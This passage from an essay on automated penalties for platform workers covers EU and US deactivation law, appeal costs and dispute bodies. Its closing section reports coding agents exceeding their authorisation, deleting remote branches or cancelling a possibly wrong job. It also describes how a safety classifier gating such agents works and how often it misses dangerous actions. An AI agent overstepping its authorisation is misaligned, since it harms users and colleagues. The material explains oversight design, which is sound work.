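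Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposed text, a company could decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. Uber may also end up paying less than it was fined. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

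### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, has stricter rules for companies that organise work through an app or website. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It has no exception for consent or emergencies. A ride-hailing company whose monitor detects signs of drunkenness at three in the morning would therefore need somebody on duty to end the driver's shift.

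The rule is harder to apply to identity checks. When an app refuses to let a courier start work because a selfie does not match, the platform might argue that the courier failed to log in and that it did not restrict the account. The courier loses the same income either way, so the phrase about equivalent harm seems to cover a lasting refusal. Article 7 of the directive separately bans platforms from identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with biometric data stored in a database. That wording seems aimed at searches through many people's faces, so a platform could argue that it may still compare a selfie with the same worker's earlier photograph.

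Article 10 also requires a platform to employ enough people to review decisions. These reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A reviewer whose rating fell each time they cleared a worker the software had flagged would have a good case that the platform was breaking this rule.

Article 11 requires the platform to give the worker written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect, and to name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A message like the one Neddra Lira got from Amazon, which cited an unspecified violation of the terms of service, would not meet this standard.

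However, the directive does not require platforms to give advance notice or to keep paying a suspended worker. A courier who earns $2,000 a month would lose about $930 in the two weeks before a reply was due. The deadlines also run from different dates. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting the decision, but the two weeks for a reply start when the platform receives the request for review. On a literal reading, a courier wrongly suspended on 1 March who asked for a review on 10 March should be back at work by 15 March, but might not get an answer until 24 March. National laws could remove this mismatch by counting both periods from the request, or by requiring platforms to look for mistakes without waiting for a request.

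These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because most platforms classify their workers as self-employed. But Article 11 excludes workers who also count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. The directive also covers only platform work, so the employees in Amazon's French warehouses and the students whom software flags for cheating have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

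The directive comes closest to regulating accuracy by requiring platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, and may have to modify the system or stop using it. The directive does not mention error rates, even in its long list of facts that platforms must disclose about their systems, such as the main parameters behind a decision and their relative importance.

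Workers' representatives could still ask for them. When a platform plans to introduce or substantially change a monitoring system, it must consult the representatives, who may bring in an expert. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. An expert who requested a blind re-review of a few hundred suspensions, with the results broken down by group, would learn far more from it than from the parameters. A platform that breaks the rules on automated management can be fined up to the same maximum as under the GDPR.

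### Which countries met the deadline

A directive generally binds private companies in a country only once that country has written it into national law, and the deadline for this was 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, based on a count by the news site EUobserver. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, lists only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Lithuania may have acted at the last moment, or the earlier count may have missed it.

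Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms still cannot demand a reply within two weeks, unless their national law already provides something similar. In the meantime, they can use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state.

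National laws will also determine how useful the consultation rights are. In Germany, works councils normally exercise such rights, but Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes a January 2026 ruling by the Federal Labour Court that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own works council. If couriers have no representatives, the directive only requires the platform to inform them directly of major changes to its systems, and they may have no expert to ask how often the monitor is wrong.

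Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws as they adopt the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid reason for reducing protection that workers already have.

### Seattle's rules for delivery workers

The EU rules mostly govern who decides on a penalty and what the worker is told. They do little to regulate whether the reason is a good one, so a human manager who removes a driver for a low average rating may comply with Article 22 while relying on the same number the software used. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2023 that also regulates the reason for a penalty. It covers app-based workers such as couriers and grocery shoppers but not ride-hailing drivers, who have Washington State's separate appeal system.

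Seattle's deactivation ordinance is reprinted in an appendix to *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The ordinance requires companies to give workers a written deactivation policy in their main language, specific enough for them to understand how to avoid breaking it. The policy must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. The ordinance lists grounds that fail this test, including how many hours somebody works, how many offers they reject, and an average customer rating on its own.

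Before deactivating anyone, the company must conduct a fair and objective investigation and show that the violation more likely than not happened (proof "by a preponderance of the evidence"). The penalty must be in proportion to the offence and take account of mitigating circumstances, such as the worker's record. Under these rules, Amazon would have had to look into the locked gates before it removed Stephen Normandin, and consider his almost four years of high ratings.

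The law makes an exception for "egregious misconduct", which includes endangering people, threatening or harassing them, and intentionally causing economic harm. A company may deactivate a worker accused of it immediately and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. An allegation of fraud is enough, because fraud causes economic harm intentionally. In the courier example, the platform could deactivate all 288 flagged couriers at once. If the investigation took the full 14 days and cleared 178 honest couriers, those couriers would have lost about $166,000 in total. The exception makes sense for violence, where a delay could get somebody hurt, but less sense for a disputed refund, because the platform could hold back the disputed money while the courier kept working.

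Uber and Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, asked the courts to block the ordinance but did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations itself. They argued first that the city violated their freedom of speech by forcing them to write policies and dictating what the policies could contain. They also argued that "reasonably related" was too vague to follow and that the city's examples made it more confusing.

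On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that the ordinance regulates conduct, the closing of accounts, and affects speech only incidentally. The court noted that a law against racial discrimination in hiring forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", and nobody treats that as a regulation of speech. Even if the policies were speech, they would be commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly, and the companies could tell workers that they disagreed with the rules. On vagueness, the court reasoned that judges routinely apply the word "reasonable" and that the list of examples makes it clearer.

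The court also suggested that Seattle might distrust ratings in delivery work because customers, unlike passengers, don't see the journey and so can't judge whether the driver was safe. The city also had its own reason, believing that racial bias is highly likely to affect ratings. A human reviewer who saw only the average rating would not remove that bias.

Mark Bennett, one of the three judges, dissented in part. He agreed that the ordinance was clear enough but thought it did compel speech, because a company has to publish its view of what safety and efficiency require, and people disagree about how to balance the two. He would have sent the case back to the lower court.

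The victory has had limited practical effect. The court decided only whether to block the ordinance during the lawsuit, and the two sides had already agreed to suspend enforcement until the appeals were over. The city also cannot fine companies for unwarranted deactivations until June 2027, although the ordinance lets workers sue over any violation before then.

### New York City's Local Law 52

In January 2026, New York City's council passed a law for ride-hailing drivers over the veto of Eric Adams, then the outgoing mayor, who had predicted an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy. According to Hoodline (2026), Local Law 52 allows large companies to deactivate a driver only for just cause or genuine economic reasons, and requires 14 days' notice except in cases of egregious misconduct. Drivers can also appeal to the city's consumer and worker protection department, so someone outside the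 company can review the decision. Neither the GDPR's Article 22 nor Article 11 of the directive requires an outside reviewer at that stage.

Uber and Lyft sued in June. Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026) reports Uber's claim that the law would shield drivers who behave dangerously or threaten people, and would damage the company's reputation. According to Quartz (2026), Uber's complaint also objected to the appeals, saying the city would presume every deactivation wrongful unless the company proved otherwise. Uber said it would also have to show riders' comments and complaints to the drivers under investigation, which could endanger riders' privacy and help fraudsters avoid detection.

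On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods blocked it while the lawsuits continue, mainly because the Constitution limits laws that interfere with existing contracts. *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that he found the law probably "substantially impairs" the companies' contracts with drivers. A city can justify such interference if it serves a broad social or economic interest. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Woods thought this law protected only a narrow class of drivers and interfered with the companies' right to police the safety of their platforms. The city's consumer and worker protection department said that it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering how to defend the law, according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*.

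The rulings on Seattle and New York do not contradict each other. The Ninth Circuit considered speech and vagueness, while Woods relied on contracts, and his court in Manhattan does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The laws also differ, because New York's might have required companies to take back drivers they had removed without the required notice as far back as 2019. Uber estimated that more than 12,000 drivers could ask to return. A law that applied only to future deactivations would probably be easier to defend.

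The "narrow class" reasoning is open to question. Uber made a similar argument in Europe with its figure of 126 drivers. Few drivers lose their accounts in any one year, but every driver runs the risk, just as most people who benefit from a right to a fair trial never stand trial. A small number of deactivations limits the total harm from wrongful ones, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each driver. Having fewer cases also makes it cheaper for the company to investigate each one properly.

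The safety argument is weaker when a passenger accuses a driver of assault. Local Law 52 exempts egregious misconduct from its notice period, so the driver would not have kept driving for 14 days. The argument is stronger when a company has a weak suspicion of something serious, such as two vague complaints about a driver's manner. If the company has to prove its case to an outside body, it may take the driver back because the evidence is too weak, and the next passenger could be harmed if that decision is wrong. Seattle's approach of acting first and investigating within a fixed time suits these cases better than a choice between full notice and none.

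Uber's privacy objection also has some merit, since a driver who learns the details of a complaint can often work out which passenger made it. But a driver cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A company could tell the driver the date and the alleged conduct, leave out the passenger's words, and let the outside reviewer read the original complaint.

A legal right to appeal helps workers only if companies provide the appeal. California's Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based drivers, requires companies to give deactivated drivers an appeals process. In April 2026, the group Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber for allegedly ignoring this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber*). The group says that drivers lose access without learning why and cannot challenge the decision.

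### The missing number

The four sets of rules overlap less than their shared purpose would suggest. An employer that satisfies one of them may fail another.

| Rules | Who decides | What the worker receives | Time limits | How sure the company must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not software alone | Information about how automated decisions work and a way to challenge them | None in the article | Not stated |
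| Platform Work Directive | A human being | Written reasons, a contact person and a review on request | Reasons by the day the decision takes effect, reply within two weeks | Not stated |
| Seattle's ordinance | The company, after an investigation | A specific written policy in advance | 14 days to investigate after an immediate deactivation | More likely than not |
| Local Law 52 (blocked) | The company, with an appeal to the city | Advance notice and an outside review | 14 days' notice, except for egregious misconduct | Just cause, which Uber says it would have to prove |

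Seattle's "more likely than not" standard comes closest of these rules to setting a number. It requires a probability of guilt above 50%, whereas the illustrative cost ratio for permanent deactivation implies a threshold of 98%.

In the courier example, a platform that deactivated people on the flag alone would break Seattle's rule. If it added reviewers as accurate as Duolingo's proctors under their new instructions, and the evidence were equally strong in every case, it could lawfully deactivate everyone whose flag the reviewers upheld, even though 42% of those people would be innocent.

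Seattle's standard applies to one case at a time, so it does not limit the total number of wrongful penalties. A company that investigated 10,000 suspected violations a year and was 90% sure of each one it upheld would easily comply, whether it wrongly removed ten workers or several hundred. To limit the total, a regulator would have to require companies to re-review a random sample of penalties, and set a maximum share of each type that could be wrongful. It would also have to require figures on missed violations, because companies could otherwise meet the limit by no longer enforcing rules that protect the public.

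Until a legislature sets an error limit, employers have to choose their own. These rules allow them to demand stronger evidence than the law requires, or to give a warning where the evidence would not support a deactivation. A platform in the EU could include its chosen limit and its measured error rates in the evaluation that the directive requires every two years. The workers' representatives would then have a figure to dispute, and the platform would have to explain any year in which it exceeded its own limit.

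## Who pays when a penalty is contested

An employer that stays within its own error limit will still penalise some innocent people. Most of them can get their pay or their work back only by contesting the penalty, which takes time and money. The more of that time and money has to come from workers, the fewer wrongful penalties they will challenge, and the less reason the employer has to avoid imposing them.

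### The costs of a contest

Where no law or agreement provides otherwise, the costs usually fall as follows.

| Cost | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|
| Pay lost while the contest runs | The worker |
| Time spent on forms, calls and hearings | The worker |
| Gathering evidence | The worker, even if the firm holds the records |
| Fees for arbitration or court | The worker, at least to start a case |
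| Representation | The worker, unless a union or charity helps |
| The reviewer's time | The firm |
| Risk to customers if the worker stays on | Customers, and the firm if it is liable for harm |

The firm decides how much time a reviewer spends on a case. It can also remove the risk to customers by suspending the worker before it investigates. That may be right when the accusation is serious, but a worker who may be innocent then loses pay to prevent harm to customers that might not have happened.

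Lost pay is often the largest cost. Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes Steve McDougall, who delivered food by e-bike in Massachusetts for two apps. Uber Eats deactivated him for "fraudulent activity" without further explanation, and his income in a good week fell from $900 to $500. He won his appeal after several months. Keegan Lee, a DoorDash courier who failed a face check, earned $225 a week instead of $350 for the three months his appeal took, a loss of about $1,600. He borrowed money and eventually moved in with his father. Both men would have lost more without a second app to work for.

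An Uber spokesperson said 99% of appeals are resolved within three days. Even if true, this may be little comfort to McDougall, because a quick answer may be a refusal and the remaining 1% may include the most serious cases.

### When a contest is worth the trouble

A worker who cares only about money should contest a penalty if

chance of winning × value regained > cost of contesting

Suppose a driver who normally earns $200 a day could regain $2,000 through arbitration. It would cost him $600, made up of a $200 fee and two days he could have spent working for another app. Arbitration is worthwhile only if his chance of winning is above 30% (600/2,000). A different fee or number of days would change that threshold, and therefore which drivers give up.

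| Terms | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $200 fee and two days' work | 30% |
| $200 fee, refunded if he wins, and two days' work | 27% |
| No fee and two days' work | 20% |
| No fee, and a free representative who cuts his own work to half a day | 5% |

With only $500 at stake, the first set of terms would deter him from contesting the penalty even if he were certain to win. Small penalties, such as a lost bonus, can therefore go unchallenged no matter how often they are wrong.

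The right-hand side of the formula excludes pay lost during the contest because a suspended driver loses it whether or not he contests. But without back pay, delay reduces what a driver regains by winning. For example, a driver who challenges a ten-day suspension and wins after six weeks gets only a clean record.

The formula also leaves out whether the driver is innocent. An honest driver whose only evidence is a call the company recorded may have a worse chance of winning than a fraudster with a good excuse. A driver who doesn't know what he is accused of cannot estimate his chance.

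### Arbitration at Amazon Flex

A driver has more to lose from a permanent deactivation. If an account brings in $500 a month more than the driver's next best option, a year's access is worth $6,000, and a contest that costs $600 is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 10%. Yet Bloomberg reported in 2021 that few Amazon Flex drivers paid the $200 arbitration fee, because they thought it a waste of time and money.

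Their reasons fit the formula. Neddra Lira cleared about $80 from a four-hour route, so the fee was equivalent to ten hours' work. The internal appeal gave drivers little reason for optimism. Lira and Stephen Normandin, who lost access on the same day, each got a series of stock replies and then, 26 days after losing access, a final refusal from a sender called "SYAM". A former employee of a support centre said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. Ryan Cope, a driver near Denver, also had little to gain from winning. He had already decided that he could not meet the software's demands on snowy dirt roads, so he expected to lose the job again if he got it back.

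Some drivers also could not afford to wait. Lira stopped paying her mortgage in the months after her deactivation, and her car was repossessed two days after Christmas. Getting it back cost her $2,800 in missed payments, repossession and storage fees. A driver in that position may not have $200 to spend on a case, even a good one, and without a car she cannot take delivery work elsewhere.

### What a wrongful penalty costs the firm

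If wrongful penalties cost a firm nothing, it has little reason to reduce them. In the courier example, spending an hour investigating each flag would leave the platform about $2,600 a month worse off, because the earnings saved would go to the 178 honest couriers cleared, not to the platform.

Including back pay changes the result. If just two of those 178 couriers would otherwise have contested their suspensions and won $2,000 each, the investigation would pay for itself. If half would have contested and 80% of those would have won, it would save the platform about $142,000 in back pay.

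A firm that owes back pay for wrongful suspensions can reduce the bill by making fewer mistakes or by making suspensions harder to contest. Halving the number of couriers who contest saves as much back pay as halving the number of wrongful suspensions, and making the appeal form confusing is cheaper than improving the monitor. Back pay therefore works best alongside rules that make suspensions easy to contest.

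Even then the firm does not bear the full harm. If 40% of wrongly suspended couriers win back pay, the firm pays for 40% of the lost earnings. Economists usually propose dividing the harm by the chance that the firm has to pay, so each courier who wins would receive $5,000 for a $2,000 loss. A firm could achieve much the same without overpaying anyone if it re-reviewed penalties at random and compensated wrongly penalised workers without waiting for them to ask.

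### Washington's union-run appeals

Washington State moves several of these costs away from the driver. A ride-hailing company that deactivates a driver must tell them how to reach the Driver Resource Center, which the Drivers Union runs under a state contract. The union interviews the driver, collects evidence and asks the company for its reasons. The law gives the company 30 days to answer, according to the Washington State Legislature, but Uber agreed to two weeks. The two sides then have 30 days to settle informally. If they fail, a panel with a neutral member acceptable to both sides can make a binding decision and award back pay. The company must show just cause, as the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries explained when it approved Uber's agreement in 2023.

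Drivers may get free representation, but passengers pay for it rather than the company. The law funds the centre through a charge of 15 cents a trip, adjusted for inflation, and describes the money as a "pass-through of passenger fares". The charge is the same however many drivers the company wrongly deactivates, so the company's financial incentive to be accurate comes from back pay, not from the cost of the union's lawyers.

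According to Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, the union calculates a claim by adding up the driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation, dividing by 84 to get a daily average, multiplying by the number of days lost and adding interest at 12% a year. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 12 weeks averaged $100 a day, so a claim for 41 lost days would come to $4,100, plus at most about $55 in interest.

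To prove the $8,400, a union representative used to spend 20 to 25 minutes photographing earnings screens on the driver's phone, during an interview of 30 to 60 minutes. The legal team then spent two to three hours copying the figures into a spreadsheet and calculating interest. When a screenshot was missing, or came from August of the wrong year, the driver had to come back. Some drivers could not open the app, so they could not see their earnings. The company might supply its records, but usually only late in the process and if the two sides disagreed about the amount.

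The researchers built FareShare, a tool that retrieves a driver's trip data through an outside service and writes the report. Staff spent two to three minutes collecting the data and about two producing the report. In a three-month trial, 35 of 178 linked accounts delivered no data, and representatives kept taking screenshots as a backup. Some drivers were alarmed when Uber emailed them that someone had signed in from Chicago. Lawyers also found an unplanned use for the tool's location data, which let them prove that a trip had taken place when a company had left it out of its own records.

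Much of this work was avoidable. Washington requires companies to keep trip receipts downloadable through the app or a website for two years, but that does not help a driver who cannot log in. A company could attach 12 weeks of earnings records to the deactivation notice at almost no cost.

Seattle's original rules set a standard amount of $200 a day for cases where the platform would neither supply earnings records nor accept the driver's. For the driver who averaged $100, a company that withheld its records would owe $8,200 instead of $4,100. But for a driver who averaged $250, withholding records would save the company money. The better default is the higher of the standard amount and the driver's own estimate.

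When Nagaraj Rao and colleagues interviewed the union in late 2024, it had helped more than 1,400 drivers get back onto the apps and recovered about $3.5 million. The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025) gives later totals of nearly 2,000 drivers and more than $11.5 million, although that sum includes claims over pay and other labour standards. Drivers pay no fee, and the union had an 80% success rate in Seattle, so few drivers with an eligible case have a financial reason not to contest.

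Burcea reports that the median wait for reactivation fell from 11 weeks to 41 days once the Seattle centre took a case. This is hard to reconcile with the 111-day median for reactivated drivers, unless the two counts start at different points. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* says drivers can use accrued sick pay while they wait, and Uber's *Washington state driver information* says they may be entitled to unemployment benefits. A wrongly deactivated driver who uses sick pay this way has less left for an illness.

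The law's largest gap is that it excludes serious allegations such as fraud. A driver wrongly accused of fraud loses the neutral panel and the right to back pay under this process, so the company can save money by choosing the more serious allegation. The exclusion would be harder to abuse if the company first had to show the panel some evidence of fraud.

Other states may copy parts of this system. Walk-Morris reports that an Illinois law passed in August 2026 allows drivers to unionise and prepares the way for an appeals process.

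### The California lawsuit

California's Proposition 22 promises an appeals process but does not specify what it must include. No state agency is responsible for enforcing it, according to CalMatters (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on lawsuits such as the one Rideshare Drivers United, which has about 20,000 members, brought against Uber in April 2026. Deactivated drivers say they deal first with what seem to be bots, then with agents who read from a script and cannot reinstate anyone. Uber says it provides a clear appeals process and calls the lawsuit a "publicity stunt".

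The drivers' accounts show why evidence alone may not be enough. Mirwais Noory said that after Uber removed him over safety concerns, he tried without success to show it dash-cam video. Devins Baker thinks he lost his account because he braked hard to avoid a person on the freeway and a passenger without a seat belt fell from his seat. He can only guess, since he never learned who had complained. According to the group's Bay Area chair, drivers in California also have no unemployment insurance because they are not employees.

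In the suit, the driver group asks the court to declare that Uber has broken the terms of Proposition 22 and so cannot treat its drivers as independent contractors. According to JURIST's *California ride-share driver group sues Uber*, such a ruling would expose Uber to claims under the state's labour code. The drivers' lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan, plans to use the ruling in individual arbitrations to seek back pay for unfair deactivations. The suit could settle a question that thousands of drivers would otherwise each have to argue.

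A win would make the lack of an appeals process extremely expensive for Uber. But the incentive would be poorly targeted, because Uber's liability would depend on how it classifies all its drivers, not on how many it wrongly removed. As of April, the case had no trial date.

### Legal costs in the Horizon case

The cost of going to court can use up most of what workers win. From about 1999 the Post Office, which the British state owns, ran its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated what was in effect a flag as proof. It told the subpostmaster, the self-employed manager of the branch, to make up the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Faults in the software had caused many of the shortfalls.

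Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, fought a claim over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself and lost in 2007. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him. Counting only those two sums, refusing to pay the £25,000 made financial sense only if his chance of winning was above 93% (321/346). In England the loser usually pays the winner's costs, so a worker risks more by opposing a firm that spends heavily on lawyers.

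Later, 555 subpostmasters sued together, with money from a litigation funder that would receive part of the proceeds in return. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, or 80% of the settlement, leaving roughly £21,000 for each claimant. Many claimants had lost their homes, businesses or reputations. The government later set up a further compensation scheme for them and paid their legal costs separately.

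The claimants got a poor return according to the formula, but their case established that Horizon was unreliable, which helped other subpostmasters to overturn convictions. Anyone who proves that a monitor is faulty helps everyone else it has flagged, yet a worker deciding whether to contest considers only their own gain. This is a good reason for unions, regulators or the firm to pay for test cases.

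### Independent dispute bodies in the EU

Social media users in the EU can contest a platform's decision much more cheaply than by going to court. The Digital Services Act allows certified independent bodies to review platforms' decisions, including closed accounts. The European Commission says that users can usually get a review free or for a nominal fee. Platforms pay the rest. ADR Center, for example, charges users nothing, and its *Service Fees* defines a simple case as one that takes no more than two hours of professional work.

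Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, started with €15 million from Meta's Oversight Board. In October 2024 MarketBeat reported that it would charge platforms €95 a case and users €5, to stop people "gaming or abusing" the system. Under its *Rules of Procedure*, any user who won would get the €5 back. The centre has since dropped the user fee.

According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

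| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The system has barely worked for suspended accounts. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about them, over 5,000 of which were eligible, but the centre could review the content in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the ban, or sent the user's profile text instead. The centre also does not accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a European accused of the same thing as Gigi Coloma would have to look elsewhere.

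A user who wins may still get nothing, because the decisions are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report the results of User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. TikTok ended up handling the content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. A shop owner with €2,000 at stake on Instagram would therefore expect to gain less than €140 on average, although that may still justify filling in a form that is free to submit.

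The fees are too small to make platforms more careful. At €95 per decision, Appeals Centre Europe's 10,285 decisions would have cost all platforms just under €1 million in total. Because platforms pay by the case, they also save money when users don't know about the dispute bodies, and the centre complains that platforms do too little to inform them. The centre received 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, far fewer than the 11.9 million complaints Meta received in six months about closed Instagram accounts in the EU.

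User Rights begins each case by sending the complaint to the platform, which can reverse its decision without a ruling. This step looks cheap and effective. It settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from over half at one platform to about 2% at another. The Commission is now studying dispute settlement bodies' costs, their access to platforms' data and whether their decisions can be enforced across borders, according to Tar (2026), in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*.

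### Do free contests attract groundless claims?

Firms reasonably worry that people will contest anything if it is free, and the EU figures give this some support. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and User Rights rejected 4,281 of 8,749 cases as inadmissible. But Appeals Centre Europe had added platforms and types of dispute in the meantime, and about half of the User Rights rejections were for disputes outside the law's scope, so those people may have had good cases but sent them to the wrong place. When Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content, it found against the platform 59% of the time, which would be surprising if most claims were groundless.

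Groundless claims also cost less than one might expect. Suppose all 90 fraudsters in the courier example contest their suspensions. Reviewing their cases at an hour each costs $3,600. If reviewers wrongly reinstate a fifth of them, those 18 do another $3,600 of damage in a month, bringing the total to $7,200. Four honest couriers who gave up because of a fee would together lose $8,000.

A charge can still be useful if it deters the guilty more than the innocent. Suppose an honest courier has an 80% chance of winning back $2,000, a fraudster has a 20% chance, and contesting takes $100 worth of either person's time. A flat fee of $300 is just enough to make contesting pointless for the fraudster. A deposit refunded to anyone who wins would have to be $375 to have the same effect, because the fraudster sometimes gets it back. But it would cost the honest courier only $75 on average.

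A deposit works only if reviewers can tell honest couriers from fraudsters. If honest couriers also won just 20% of their appeals, any charge that deterred fraudsters would deter them too. A firm should test its reviewers before it introduces a deposit. It should also collect the money only from people who lose, out of earnings it still owes them, since someone who has just lost their income may not have $375. The Digital Services Act goes further and exempts users who lose from paying the platform's fees unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

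### Does pay during suspension reward the guilty?

Suspending every flagged courier on full pay for 14 days would cost the courier platform about $269,000, and it would get no deliveries in return. Of that, $84,000 would go to fraudsters, which many people would find hard to accept.

Back pay avoids most of the problem. The investigation clears 187 people, nine of them fraudsters, and paying only them costs about $175,000. But honest couriers first have to get through two weeks without income. A firm could give everyone under investigation an advance on their average earnings and recover it from those it confirms are guilty. It would not recover every advance, but the loss would be smaller than the cost of paying everyone.

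Paying workers during suspension also gives the firm a reason to investigate quickly. A courier who earns $2,000 a month costs the firm about $67 for each day of paid suspension, more than the $40 for an hour's investigation. If the suspension is unpaid, each day of delay costs the courier that $67 and the firm nothing. But guilty workers would have a reason to prolong a paid suspension, so the pay should stop if a worker misses a reasonable deadline to reply.

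The case for paying workers while they are suspended is strongest when the evidence behind the flag is weak and the firm suspends people mainly to protect customers. Those customers benefit from the precaution, and it is unfair to make an innocent worker pay for it. When the firm already has strong evidence, back pay with interest for workers who are later cleared is usually enough.

### Moving the costs

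A penalty should lapse if the firm misses its deadline to answer the worker's challenge, unless the firm can show an outside reviewer that somebody would be in danger. A rule that the firm must answer within two weeks does little if the worker stays suspended when it doesn't. Washington allows 30 days for the company's explanation and another 30 for informal talks, so a worker can wait two months before a panel hears the case, and one without savings may accept a poor settlement in the meantime.

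Interest on back pay compensates for some of the wait, but not for the losses it causes. At 12% a year, a month's interest on $2,000 is $20, whereas Lira's delay cost her $2,800 in payments and fees. A fair award would include such losses if they are documented. The firm might reasonably deduct what a worker earned elsewhere during hours they would have spent on its app, but not what McDougall earned by working extra hours to make up part of his loss.

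The burden of proof determines who loses when a record is missing. If it rests on the worker, a firm can win by failing to look for the evidence. Normandin faced this problem with Amazon's support logs, as did subpostmasters with Horizon. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the data that might have provided that evidence.

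The burden of proof should rest on whoever holds the data. A worker would give a specific account, such as the date and address of a locked gate, and the firm would have to produce its logs or drop the penalty. The worker would have to prove only what the firm could not know, for example by supplying their own dash-cam footage.

This rule will let some guilty people win. Appeals Centre Europe already applies a version of it when it finds for users by default. It upheld about two thirds of the account suspensions it could examine. If the suspensions it couldn't examine were similar, making its default decisions binding would restore roughly two rightly suspended accounts for each wrongly suspended one. The two groups may differ, because platforms may be more willing to send the content when they expect to win. In any case, a platform could prevent undeserved wins by keeping the post it banned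 someone for and sending it when asked.

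## When the monitored worker is an AI agent

Companies also monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and choose each step themselves. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, and a wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. Whoever runs the monitor still has to define a violation, measure its errors and decide how many to accept. But the usual penalty is a blocked command rather than a lost job, so an error rate that would be indefensible for couriers may be reasonable for agents.

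### What auto mode checks

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier gives or refuses permission instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not check file reads or searches, because they change nothing. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because the user can reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. It checks nearly everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

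A violation here is a risky action that the user did not authorise. More than twenty rules describe risky actions, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company or changing shared systems. Authorisation is harder to judge, because two people reading the same request might disagree about what it allowed. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic therefore treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

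### A quick check, then a slower one

The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, a slower one reads the same text and reasons through it before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both checks. It counted false blocks among 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses among 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than it should have.

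| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. This makes it about as accurate as the reviewer in the courier example, who cleared 90% of honest couriers and 10% of fraudsters.

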